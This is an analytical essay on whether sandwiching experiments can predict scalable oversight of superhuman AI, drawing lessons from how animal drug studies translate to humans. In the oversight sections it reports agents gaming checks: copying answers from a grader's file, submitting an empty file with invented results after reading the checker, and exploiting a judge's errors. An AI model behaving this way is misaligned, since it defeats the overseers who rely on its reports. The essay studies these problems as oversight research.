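# Can sandwiching experiments predict whether oversight will work on superhuman AI?

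## What a sandwiching experiment is and what it should predict

A sandwiching experiment tests a method for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. People who know less than the system try to get reliable work out of it, and experts who know more than the system then check how well they did. The name refers to the system's ability, which lies between the abilities of the two groups. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. The experiments are practice for supervising a system that outperforms the best human experts at its task, when nobody can check the result. Whether we can learn much about that harder situation from them is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants to predict.

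### Supervising a system that knows more

Developers of language models rely heavily on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that this works very well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It stops working, in their example, when a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, because human raters could not reliably tell whether the program does what the user intended or is safe to run. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a supervisor judge or train an AI system that outperforms the supervisor at the task.

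Cotra's example used a large language model of the time, GPT-3. It had learned from a lot of text about symptoms and illnesses, and Cotra suspected that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But that advice was hard to elicit, because training had taught GPT-3 to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a health question is often what a random internet user would write.

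*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which reports the first test of the proposal, defines two terms to describe this gap. A system is capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as a little further training on good examples, makes it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when simply asked to do the task.

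When people try to correct a misaligned health adviser by rating its answers, raters who know less medicine than the model can only reward what sounds right, so training will produce answers that sound right. Checking for consistency does not solve this problem. Laypeople could ask the model the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same, but Bowman and colleagues do not expect this strategy to work in every case. The model has also absorbed outdated and debunked research, and a popular medical error may well be as stable across prompts as a medical fact.

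Superhuman ability alone does not make oversight difficult. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned entirely from games against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It began with random play, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Top players probably could not recognise some of its moves as good. But Cotra excluded it as a case study because the rules of Go determine who has won, and that result is enough to train the program without a person judging any moves. Cotra wanted tasks without such a signal, which the proposal calls "fuzzy", such as giving advice, summarising research and writing stories.

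### Three parties and two loops

The proposal gives three parties fixed roles. The overseers understand the task and want it done well, but lack the knowledge or skill to do it reliably or to tell whether the model has. The model has most or all of the knowledge and skill the task requires, but does not reliably use it. The experts can judge the work properly, and their judgement is the expert reference, the standard researchers use to score the overseers at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to solve small programming puzzles. People who cannot code then try to reach the same performance with their own procedure. In another, the overseers speak only one of the two languages in a translation task.

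Cotra suggested several ways to help the overseers. Researchers could train models to explain technical terms or to find and summarise relevant papers, split a problem among many people, or get the model to explain its reasons in simpler words. Any such procedure is called a protocol. Irving and Askell anticipated the idea in 2019, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight.

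Bowman and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the overseers repeatedly try to align the model and check the results until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts examine the model's behaviour only after the inner loop ends, ideally by comparing the model with one that they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the protocol in light of the experts' findings and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any protocol of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often the protocol fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

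To keep the loops separate, the overseers may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In the health example, the laypeople may consult neither clinicians nor the medical literature. Cotra endorsed a strict reading under which no data from the experts enters the training process. The rule exists because overseers of a superhuman system would have no experts to turn to. It looks artificial in the health example because anyone who really wanted good health advice would call a doctor.

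For the same reason, Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let overseers complete the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", with no feedback from the outer loop, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. A good score in the tenth round of revisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the researchers have fitted the protocol to the experts' verdicts on those particular tasks. Burns and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, so they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until late in the project.

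Cotra also saw no particular reason for the tools that assist overseers to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, provided that the tools contain none of the experts' knowledge and that similar tools work in several domains and for overseers of differing ability. Other researchers dispute this. Even if the forecast is right, it covers only a small step past expert level.

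Since then, experiments have filled the three roles with different people and machines. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to non-experts who want a website but cannot specify it properly. The model writes a requirements document, and the evaluator, who takes no part in producing it, scores how closely it matches what the user wanted. In the paper's large-scale runs, one language model plays the user and another does the scoring. In other experiments, an answer key replaces the experts, or human debaters replace the AI system. Each substitution makes an experiment cheaper or cleaner, but it also adds an assumption that researchers must make before applying the result to people who supervise a superhuman system.

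### Protocols, a measure and a hazard

In debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a judge who knows less than they do and decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Its promise depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an opponent can easily refute a false claim, and training debaters to win should teach them to avoid making one. When the assumption fails, the same training rewards false claims that survive rebuttal.

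Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half of the time. The judge may question the AI but hears no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. An ordinary assistant may occasionally mislead the person who rates it, whereas the consultant tries to mislead the judge whenever it is assigned the wrong answer. When debate outperforms consultancy, it is therefore outperforming a deliberately bad adviser rather than an ordinary assistant.

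In weak-to-strong supervision, the overseer gets no help. Burns and colleagues train a small model on true answers, have it label new examples, and then train a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The large model might learn to copy the mistakes. The hope is that it already understands the task well enough from its earlier training that flawed labels can draw out what it knows.

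To measure success, Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR), which later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) have kept:

PGR = (result under weak supervision − weak baseline) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the small model's performance, and the strong ceiling is the large model's performance after training on true answers. Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels but would have scored 80% with true answers. The PGR is then (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small model, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with true answers.

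PGR depends heavily on the choice of baseline, so two PGR figures are comparable only if their baselines are comparable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.63% without debate, 74.74% with debate, and 77.30% with true answers as the training signal. They report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap, which is correct if the baseline is training without debate. But the judge model solves 66.70% of the problems by itself. If that is the baseline, as in Burns and colleagues' definition, the PGR would be about 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for training without debate.

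A more basic problem is that researchers can compute the ceiling only where they have true answers, so nobody can calculate a PGR for a superhuman system on a task that no one can check.

The main hazard for all these protocols is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the score the overseer gives without improving the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records some clear cases. One AI agent, which had to search a large log file for certain entries, instead found and copied precomputed answers from a file that belonged to the grading program. Another had to build and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

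When the overseer is a judge, a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which some researchers call judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that advanced systems may learn to exploit human judges' biases and prior beliefs. Kenton and colleagues observed judge hacking with an AI judge. In training without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. They could see this because they had an answer key; the scores alone would have looked like steady progress. Overseers in an inner loop have the same problem, because they stop when they are convinced, and a model that has learned to exploit their errors will convince them too.

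### Three kinds of prediction

A sandwiching result might support three predictions about a superhuman system: how reliable a protocol will be, which of two protocols will do better, and how a protocol will fail. These predictions need quite different assumptions, and researchers do not always say which one they mean. Later sections cover which predictions each kind of evidence supports.

The experiment by Michael and colleagues yields a claim of each kind. Judges answered hard questions about short stories they had not read, with help from human debaters who had read them. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies.

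We could expect people to judge debates between superhuman systems with roughly 84% accuracy only if those systems were about as hard to judge as university debaters arguing over science fiction stories, and there is no particular reason to think they will be. Yet a developer needs a reliability estimate of this kind to decide whether to trust a protocol with something important. The developer also needs to know how bad the remaining errors would be, which an accuracy figure doesn't show because it counts harmless and catastrophic errors the same.

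A prediction that debate will beat consultancy can hold even if both accuracies fall a long way, provided that debate stays ahead. A developer choosing between the two protocols could act on it without knowing either accuracy. But rankings can change too. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with the language model GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for the protocol to matter. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the ranking depends on the skill of whoever is arguing, which would be different in a superhuman system.

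Researchers can predict how a protocol will fail by examining its errors one by one. In 46% of the mistaken judgements after human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. After consultancies, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant had kept the relevant evidence obscure. Michael and colleagues reason that better debaters would miss less and better consultants would obscure more, so greater skill should help debate and harm consultancy. Researchers can begin testing this without a superhuman system by comparing debaters of different strengths. But an error analysis covers only the errors that occurred. A stronger system may defeat the judge in a way no university debater thought of, and we can't estimate how likely that is from past errors.

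## How often results in animals hold in humans

Medical researchers have long had to make predictions of this sort. They test a treatment in animals to predict whether it will work in people, which of several candidates will work best and what harm it may cause. They often learn whether they were right, because some of the treatments go on to trials in patients. Reviewers can then count how often the animal results held. Their counts differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

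### Counting the successes

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest counts of how many treatments progress from animal studies to human studies and approval. It draws on 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. For each therapy, the researchers looked up the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, and checked whether the therapy had been approved. Because development takes time, their main figures cover only the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Of these, 50% reached any human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. For all 367 therapies, the shares were 45%, 36% and 4%.

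The approval rate varied widely between fields. Only 1% of the 166 therapies for circulatory diseases, which include stroke, won approval. The rate for cancer was 20%, but that is only 3 of 15 therapies.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in humans. This is compatible with 5% approval because the 86% compares how often studies were positive, not how many therapies were approved. Across the 62 therapies with at least five published animal studies each, 79% of 1,496 animal studies and 62% of 515 clinical studies had positive results. For each therapy, they calculated the ratio between the shares of animal and clinical studies that were positive, then pooled these ratios across therapies to get 0.86.

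So it is not true that 86% of the therapies that worked in animals also worked in people. Suppose one therapy succeeds in all of its animal studies and half of its human ones, and another succeeds in half of its animal studies and all of its human ones. Their ratios of human to animal success rates are 0.5 and 2. A meta-analysis averages ratios on a logarithmic scale, so with equal weights these two would average to 1, which looks like perfect agreement even though the animal and human success rates differed for both therapies.

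High agreement and low approval can both be true for other reasons too. Half of the 281 therapies never entered a human study, so they could not be approved, whereas the agreement figure covers only therapies that had been researched a good deal. A "positive" result is also much easier to get than approval, because Ineichen and colleagues accepted a good result on any outcome and relied on each study's stated conclusions. When they looked only at randomised trials, the share of positive results fell to 50%.

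They offer two explanations for the drop between early promise and approval. Strict trials and regulators may be rejecting useful treatments, or the animal studies and the small early trials may share weaknesses that inflate the results of both. They lean towards the second, partly because treatments such as melatonin for stroke did well in animals and early trials but have not become standard practice. If they are right, some of the agreement between animal and human results comes from similar mistakes in both kinds of study. Their sample may also overstate how often animal results hold in humans, because researchers are probably more likely to review translation in fields where something has already translated.

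*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 papers that compared results in animals and humans numerically, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Only 16 of the papers dealt with efficacy or translation in general, while 77 dealt with how the body absorbs, distributes and clears a drug, and 28 with safety. Some papers scored each drug as a hit or a miss, and others measured how closely animal and human values were correlated. A score of 50% on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, but animal data that account for 50% of the variation between drugs in humans are quite informative.

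Even a single set of data can yield very different rates, so people arguing for or against animal testing can each quote a correct figure that supports them. One of the 121 papers, by Alden and colleagues, compared the results of cancer tests in rats and mice with the human evidence for 287 drugs. The rodent tests identified 73% of the drugs linked to cancer in humans, but only 20% of the drugs that caused cancer in rodents were linked to it in humans. Of the drugs that didn't cause cancer in rodents, 90% weren't linked to it in humans either. Overall, the rodent and human findings agreed for 146 of the 287 drugs, or 51%.

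Leenaars and colleagues found no factor that explained the spread, whether species, field or study size. They suggest that success may be unpredictable, but consider the evidence too poor to settle the matter. None of the 121 papers mentioned a protocol posted beforehand. In 81, the funders or authors probably had an interest in the answer, for example because they worked for a drug company or an animal rights organisation.

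A more recent review makes the choice of definition very plain. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. The studies appeared between 1990 and 2010, which left at least 15 years for the treatments to reach patients. In 251 cases, or 20.0%, there was evidence of progress to clinical trials. From these studies the reviewers identified 83 drugs whose fate in humans they could classify:

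| What counts as success | Drugs out of 83 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First drug of its kind approved for the injury tested in animals | 3 | 3.6% |
| Also counting approvals for that injury with caveats, such as a later drug of a known type | 7 | 8.4% |
| Also counting approvals only in certain countries | 12 | 14.5% |
| Also counting approvals for a different condition | 41 | 49.4% |

The last row is the least informative about the animal models. If a drug protects rats from brain injury and is later approved to prevent transplant rejection, the approval is not evidence of whether the brain injury model works.

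The 3.6% is not directly comparable with the 5% from Ineichen and colleagues because the two figures have different denominators. Ineichen and colleagues included therapies that never reached humans, whereas the 83 drugs all came from studies that had led to trials. The success rate among all drugs that looked promising in rodents would therefore be lower than 3.6%. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only three successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 10.1%.

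Even the three clear successes turned out to be doubtful. One was human growth hormone, which researchers had tested in animals with burns. In a later trial with 532 intensive-care patients, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others. Entwistle and colleagues found major safety problems with six of the seven drugs in the first two rows of the table. They added this analysis after starting the review and call it exploratory. Their criteria for a major problem include large lawsuits. Still, the animal studies had not revealed these harms, which suggests that a model can correctly predict a benefit without revealing a danger.

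### Stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot or pull it out, but brain cells die in the meantime, and researchers have spent decades looking for drugs to protect them. In a common animal experiment, a surgeon blocks an artery in a rodent's brain with a thin filament, gives the animal a drug, and later measures the infarct, the area of dead tissue.

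Many drugs passed this test. According to *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research*, tirilazad reduced infarcts by 29% on average in studies totaling 544 animals. A trial with 556 patients stopped early when the results suggested the drug did not help, and a later review of six trials concluded that it had made outcomes worse.

After a run of such failures, the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable (STAIR) published recommendations in 1999 on what animal studies should show before a drug goes to patients. STAIR advised researchers to try several doses, find out how long after the stroke the drug still works, measure behaviour as well as dead tissue, and repeat the result in other laboratories and species, according to *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

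The drug NXY-059 became the test of this approach. It traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells after a stroke. *Neuroprotection for Stroke* reports that the drug reduced infarct size by up to 43% in a meta-analysis of animal studies, protected marmosets as well as rodents, and met every STAIR criterion. In the first large trial, SAINT I, patients who received it had less disability after three months. The second, SAINT II, enrolled 3,306 patients and found no benefit.

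Gao and colleagues conclude only that this drug did not work at this dose and time in these patients, not that free radicals are harmless in stroke. The case is still discouraging for anyone who relies on a checklist, because NXY-059 had passed every item and a first human trial had seemed to confirm the animal results. In 2009, STAIR updated its recommendations to put more weight on how researchers conduct experiments: random assignment, assessors who do not know which animals received the drug, sample sizes fixed in advance, and tests in old, ill or female animals.

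Some researchers think the human trials were at fault. *How to Pick a Neuroprotective Drug in Stroke Without Losing Your Mind?* points out that almost all the larger trials up to 2013 enrolled patients four hours or more after the stroke began, although animal studies had suggested that protection was unlikely by then. On this view, the animal studies correctly predicted the failures, and the trial designers ignored them. Late treatment may explain some of the failures, but it cannot explain all of them. In one magnesium trial that Gao and colleagues describe, ambulance crews treated 1,700 patients with suspected stroke, half of them within about 45 minutes, and the drug did not reduce disability three months later.

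The trials of the drug nerinetide show the risk of explaining failures too readily. Nerinetide made no difference overall in a trial with 1,105 patients, but those who had not also received the clot-dissolving drug alteplase seemed to benefit. Laboratory data from rats, monkeys and humans then suggested that alteplase causes the body to break nerinetide down. This plausibly explained the disappointing result, so researchers ran a new trial with 850 patients who had not received a clot-dissolving drug. After 90 days, about 45% of the nerinetide group and 46% of the placebo group could live independently.

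Other researchers tried to make animal experiments as rigorous as a good clinical trial. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), which linked six American laboratories and enrolled 2,615 rodents to test six treatments. A separate centre randomly assigned the treatments and sent out the drugs in identical vials so that the surgeons could not tell them apart. Only one treatment, a physical procedure, could not be disguised. The laboratories filmed the animals' behaviour, and people at other laboratories scored the videos. After each stage, the network dropped treatments that looked futile by preset criteria. It began with young, healthy mice and later added old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure.

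Five of the six treatments were eliminated, leaving only uric acid, an antioxidant that the body produces naturally. Expert reviewers had chosen all six because they looked promising, so the result suggests that much of the earlier evidence would not hold even in rodents, let alone in people.

Nobody knows yet whether SPAN was right to choose uric acid. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* notes that the drug had already shown no overall benefit in patients who also received alteplase. It seemed to help in a subgroup of 45 patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically, which resembles SPAN's filament method. Researchers are planning a trial in such patients, but the nerinetide results are a reason to be wary of a subgroup that small.

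Some drugs have succeeded in patients. In a trial of butylphthalide with 1,216 participants, 56.7% of those given the drug had a favourable outcome, compared with 44.0% of those given placebo. Gao and colleagues regard this as one of the stronger recent results, but all 59 centres were in China. The 2026 American stroke guideline does not recommend brain-protecting drugs as a class for routine use.

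### Inflammation

The dispute over mouse models of inflammation is about whether mice respond biologically as people do. By 2013, nearly 150 trials had tested drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns, and four volunteers given a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison that triggers inflammation. They compared the results with those from mouse models of the same three conditions.

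They selected the genes whose activity changed substantially in the human groups and found mouse counterparts for 4,918 of them. The changes were very similar across the human conditions. Between injuries and burns, the squared correlation (R²) was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between mice and humans, R² never exceeded 0.09, and 47% to 63% of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

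*Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Takao and Miyakawa, 2015) reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion, finding correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, with 77% to 93% of the genes changing in the same direction. The difference came from the choice of genes, as the blog post *Pick one* (2014) explains. Takao and Miyakawa kept only genes that had changed significantly in both species, and accused the earlier team of "inappropriately biased methodologies" for including genes that had responded only in humans.

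The choice of which genes to count can greatly change the measured agreement between mice and patients. In an invented example, 100 genes change in patients. Twenty of them also change clearly in mice, 18 in the same direction as in patients. The other 80 barely change in mice, so the direction of their tiny changes is random, and about 40 match by chance. Counting all 100 genes, as Seok and colleagues did, gives about 58% agreement. Counting only the 20 that changed clearly in both species, as Takao and Miyakawa did, gives 90% from the same data.

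The teams also used different statistics. Seok and colleagues reported squared correlations, while Takao and Miyakawa reported unsquared ones, which are larger unless they are 0 or 1. Squaring 0.43 and 0.68 gives roughly 0.18 and 0.46, so using the same statistic removes some of the contrast, but by no means all of it.

Both analyses answer reasonable questions. Seok and colleagues show that most of what happens in patients has no clear counterpart in these mice, while Takao and Miyakawa show that genes that respond in both species tend to respond alike. But the second finding is little use for prediction, because picking out those genes requires human data. A researcher with only mouse data must start from the genes that change in mice. Seok and colleagues also ran the comparison that way as a check, and the correlations involving mouse genes still did not exceed 0.22.

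A third team, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), tried to avoid selecting genes. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment analysis* used the activity of every measured gene to work out which inflammatory pathways (groups of genes that act together) were more or less active in each study. It found moderate overlap between mice and humans, with a significant match in 57% of comparisons between a mouse study and a human study, against 96% of those between two human studies.

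Weidner and colleagues also found that the match depended heavily on the mouse model. Mice with an infection from injected *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria, or from a punctured bowel, matched most of the human studies well. Mice that had received a bacterial toxin through a feeding tube did not match them at all. Knowing which models match is more useful than a verdict on mice in general, but they too needed human data to find the better models. A mouse whose pathways match those in humans may also still respond differently to a drug, which none of the three teams tested.

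### Why results fail to carry over

Leenaars and colleagues report that some people think animals and humans are too different for animal experiments ever to predict human results reliably, while others think the experiments predict well enough when done properly. There is evidence for both views. A third cause of failure is that researchers sometimes measured one thing in animals and another in patients.

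Flawed experiments are common. A scientist who knows which rats received the drug may unintentionally operate on them more carefully or score their behaviour more generously. Yet Entwistle and colleagues could confirm proper random assignment in only 18% of their 1,257 studies, and could confirm that assessors were unaware of the treatment in only 34%. Most of the others gave too little detail to tell. Practice has improved slowly. A Danish survey they cite found that the share of animal studies reporting random assignment rose from 24% in 2009 to 41% in 2018.

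Small samples worsen the bias that arises when negative results go unpublished. A study with few animals can easily overestimate or underestimate a drug's effect by chance. If researchers mostly publish the overestimates, the published average will be too high even if everyone has been honest. Entwistle and colleagues suspect that this happened with progesterone for brain injury. Many rodent studies supported the drug, but it failed in two trials with more than 2,000 patients in total. They suggest that a large number of positive papers may itself be a warning sign. It may also be that only well-supported drugs get trials large enough to show failure clearly.

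If poor methods were the whole explanation, better animal studies should predict human results more reliably. The evidence on this is mixed. Ineichen and colleagues cite a review of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials and again in the final large trials, which the review attributed partly to weak methods. But a 2006 study by Hackam, which Leenaars and colleagues include, followed highly cited animal experiments and found that a clear relation between dose and effect predicted which results held in humans, while the quality of the methods did not.

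Other failures come from real differences between species, which more careful experiments cannot remove. Seok and colleagues report that a dose of endotoxin about a million times smaller than the one that kills most mice can send a person into shock. In their study, gene activity returned towards normal within four days in injured mice, but took one to six months or more in patients. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and patients, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents.

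Some apparent species differences come from how researchers design the experiments. In animal studies of cardiac arrest, researchers gave drugs after about 9.5 minutes on average, whereas patients received them after about 19.4 minutes. Stroke researchers long used young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are elderly and have other illnesses. Researchers can in principle correct such choices, but this isn't always easy. When SPAN included old mice, more than half of them died after the operation, a far higher death rate than among elderly stroke patients.

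The third cause is a mismatch in what researchers measure, which can make a prediction fail even when a drug has the same biological effect in animals and humans. Stroke researchers usually measure the size of the infarct in animals after one to three days. Trials in patients score disability months later, because patients care whether they can walk, talk and live on their own. Gao and colleagues note that two infarcts of the same size can cause very different disabilities depending on where they lie. A drug could therefore shrink infarcts in both rats and people and still leave patients no better off. In one trial, a drug that blocks an inflammatory signal reduced inflammation in patients' blood, but the trial did not show that they recovered better.

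Researchers can separate these causes to some extent. If a result disappears when careful laboratories repeat the experiment in the same species, as seems to have happened with most of SPAN's treatments, a difference between rodents and humans isn't needed to explain the failure. If the result holds up in those repeats but fails in patients, the remaining possible causes are the species, the outcome measure and the clinical trial itself. Few treatments have been through both careful repeats in animals and trials in patients, and Entwistle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the causes with their data.

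### Treatments that fail in animals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns treatments that looked good in animals. Drug developers rarely pursue treatments that looked useless in animals, and Leenaars and colleagues did not expect to find published clinical trials of them. So reviewers can estimate how often a treatment that looked good in animals fails in people, but not how often one that looked useless would have worked.

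For 49 of the therapies that Ineichen and colleagues examined, however, the first published animal study came after the first human one. Such cases could show whether animal tests would have rejected a therapy that works. But scientists who already know the result in patients may design their animal experiments to reproduce it, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence. In ordinary drug development, the number of effective drugs rejected because of animal tests remains unknown. The number of effective oversight protocols rejected will also be unknown if developers discard every protocol that does badly in a sandwiching experiment.

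## Criteria for judging a model before its target can be tested

Success rates such as those for stroke drugs become available only after many treatments have reached patients, so researchers choosing an animal model for a new kind of treatment have to judge it before then. This is especially awkward in psychiatry, because a rat can't report whether it feels hopeless. In 1984 Paul Willner proposed three criteria for animal models of depression. Researchers in the field still use these criteria, which apply fairly easily to other kinds of model.

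### Willner's three criteria

In Willner's scheme, a model has face validity if it looks like the disorder, construct validity if it shares the disorder's causes, and predictive validity if treatments work in it as they do in patients. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) describes a standard example, learned helplessness. Martin Seligman gave one group of dogs electric shocks they could not escape, and another group shocks they could. In later trials all the dogs could escape, but those from the first group passively accepted the shocks. On the usual interpretation, they had learned that nothing they did would help. The matching theory of depression is that people become depressed because they believe they are helpless.

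Learned helplessness does reasonably well on face validity, since helpless animals show many symptoms like those of depressed people. But Willner also wanted the symptoms to be specific to depression and to occur together in an identifiable group of patients. The model does worse on these criteria because it also has links to other psychiatric disorders, and it is unclear which depressed patients the animals resemble.

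To establish construct validity, researchers must be able to interpret both the animal's behaviour and the human symptom unambiguously, and must have good evidence that the two correspond and that the symptom is central to depression. For learned helplessness, this depends largely on whether the dogs really formed a belief about their situation, and whether such a belief causes depression in people. In another of Willner's examples, infant monkeys separated from their mothers react much as human infants do, presumably for the same reason. But researchers disagree about whether this reaction has much to do with depression in adults, the condition most of them want to treat.

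Predictive validity involves four checks. The model should respond to effective antidepressants of different pharmacological types. It should produce no false negatives, in which a drug that helps patients has no effect on the animals. It should produce no false positives, in which a drug that is useless in patients appears to work. Drugs that are more potent in patients should also be more potent in the model. Various antidepressants reversed helplessness in the animals, and Willner knew of no effective drug that failed to. The ineffective drugs that researchers had tried did not reverse it, although they had not tried every drug that might have produced a false positive. They could not do the fourth check because the drugs' potencies differed too little.

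Researchers need to check a model for both false negatives and false positives. A model in which every drug appeared to work would produce no false negatives, but it would be useless. Both checks require drugs whose effects in patients are already known, including some that fail, and depression researchers had such drugs in 1984.

### Objections and later criteria

Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, found that researchers used "construct validity" in several senses. Some meant that the model and the disorder had the same origin, others that the same process produced the symptoms, and many discussed only one of these. Belzung and Lemoine proposed five criteria that follow a disorder from its origins to its treatment:

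| Criterion | What should be similar in animals and people | Example from depression |
|---|---|---|
| Homological validity | The species and strain | A strain of rats prone to depression-like states |
| Pathogenic validity | What makes an individual vulnerable, and what later triggers the disorder | Separation from the mother in infancy, then stress in adulthood |
| Mechanistic validity | The process that produces the symptoms | Faulty regulation of stress hormones |
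| Face validity | Behaviour and biological markers | Loss of interest in rewards |
| Predictive validity | How triggers and treatments affect the visible signs | Recovery after long-term antidepressant treatment |

Mechanistic and face validity are separate because the same disturbance can produce different symptoms in different species. The triggers don't have to be physically alike either. A cat may frighten a rat as a bear frightens a person, and the relevant similarity is that both are threats.

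A model can do well on one criterion and badly on the rest. In the forced swim test, researchers put a rodent in water and measure how soon it stops struggling. The test mimics a single symptom of depression, and the animal need not have gone through anything like the onset of the illness. Belzung and Lemoine still rate the test highly for predicting the effects of drugs, its intended use. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, cite it as an example of a test with mediocre performance.

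Sjoberg (2017), in *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, argues that sharing a mechanism with the target matters more for a model than resembling it. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tend to choose a small reward now over a larger one later, and so does a strain of rat used to model the disorder. The children seem to be trying to shorten the whole wait. But nobody can explain the experiment's rules to a rat, so it may make the same choice for another reason. A treatment that changes the rat's choice might therefore do nothing for the child. Sjoberg adds that a model that predicts reliably may not need to satisfy the other criteria.

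*Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (Athéa and Heck, 2026) objects to all three of Willner's criteria. Face validity is hard to apply when rodent tests involve behaviour that people never show. Researchers accept such tests mainly because existing antidepressants change the behaviour. Construct validity still has too many meanings. Predictive validity can be confirmed only after somebody has tried the treatment in patients.

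The last objection is the most serious. The learned helplessness model has a good record with known antidepressants, which is some reason to trust it with similar drugs. That trust may not extend to a drug that works in an entirely new way, and its developers can't check the model's prediction until they have run the trial it was supposed to inform. The record is also less impressive if researchers chose the model because known drugs worked in it.

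Athéa and Heck propose a five-step assessment instead. Researchers state their purpose and practical constraints, check how reliable their data and interpretations are, look for similarities between model and target, work out how the similarities are connected, and then compare the available models. The similarities can be of four kinds, which they illustrate with Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys part of the brain:

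- **Material:** mice and humans both have a dorsal striatum, the region affected.
- **Functional:** the region controls movement in both.
- **Phenomena:** it degenerates both in the mouse models and in patients.
- **Induced by manipulation:** inserting the mutation into mice makes the region shrink, and patients with the mutation show the same shrinkage.

Any one of these similarities might be a coincidence, but together they form an explanation of the disease. Athéa and Heck also grade each similarity by the evidence for it. Researchers can measure the volume of a brain region directly, but they have to assume that a mouse is anxious when it avoids the open parts of a maze, so any similarity to human anxiety remains controversial.

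The grading also depends on what researchers want to know. One strain of Huntington's mice falls ill quickly, which is convenient for short experiments but unlike the slow disease in most patients. Another strain deteriorates gradually and is better suited to studying the early stages. Grading each strain for a particular use is more helpful than a general verdict on whether mice are good models. But to grade a similarity, researchers need data from both the model and the target, and in the hardest cases they lack data from the target.

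### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a model because they cannot study the target properly. Before they apply the results to the target, they need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if they knew the target well enough to establish this, they would apparently not need the model.

One option is to assume that results carry over from the model to the target unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott, reviewing Steel's book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that this rule permits the most extrapolation when researchers know least about the model and the target, because that is when they know of the fewest differences between them.

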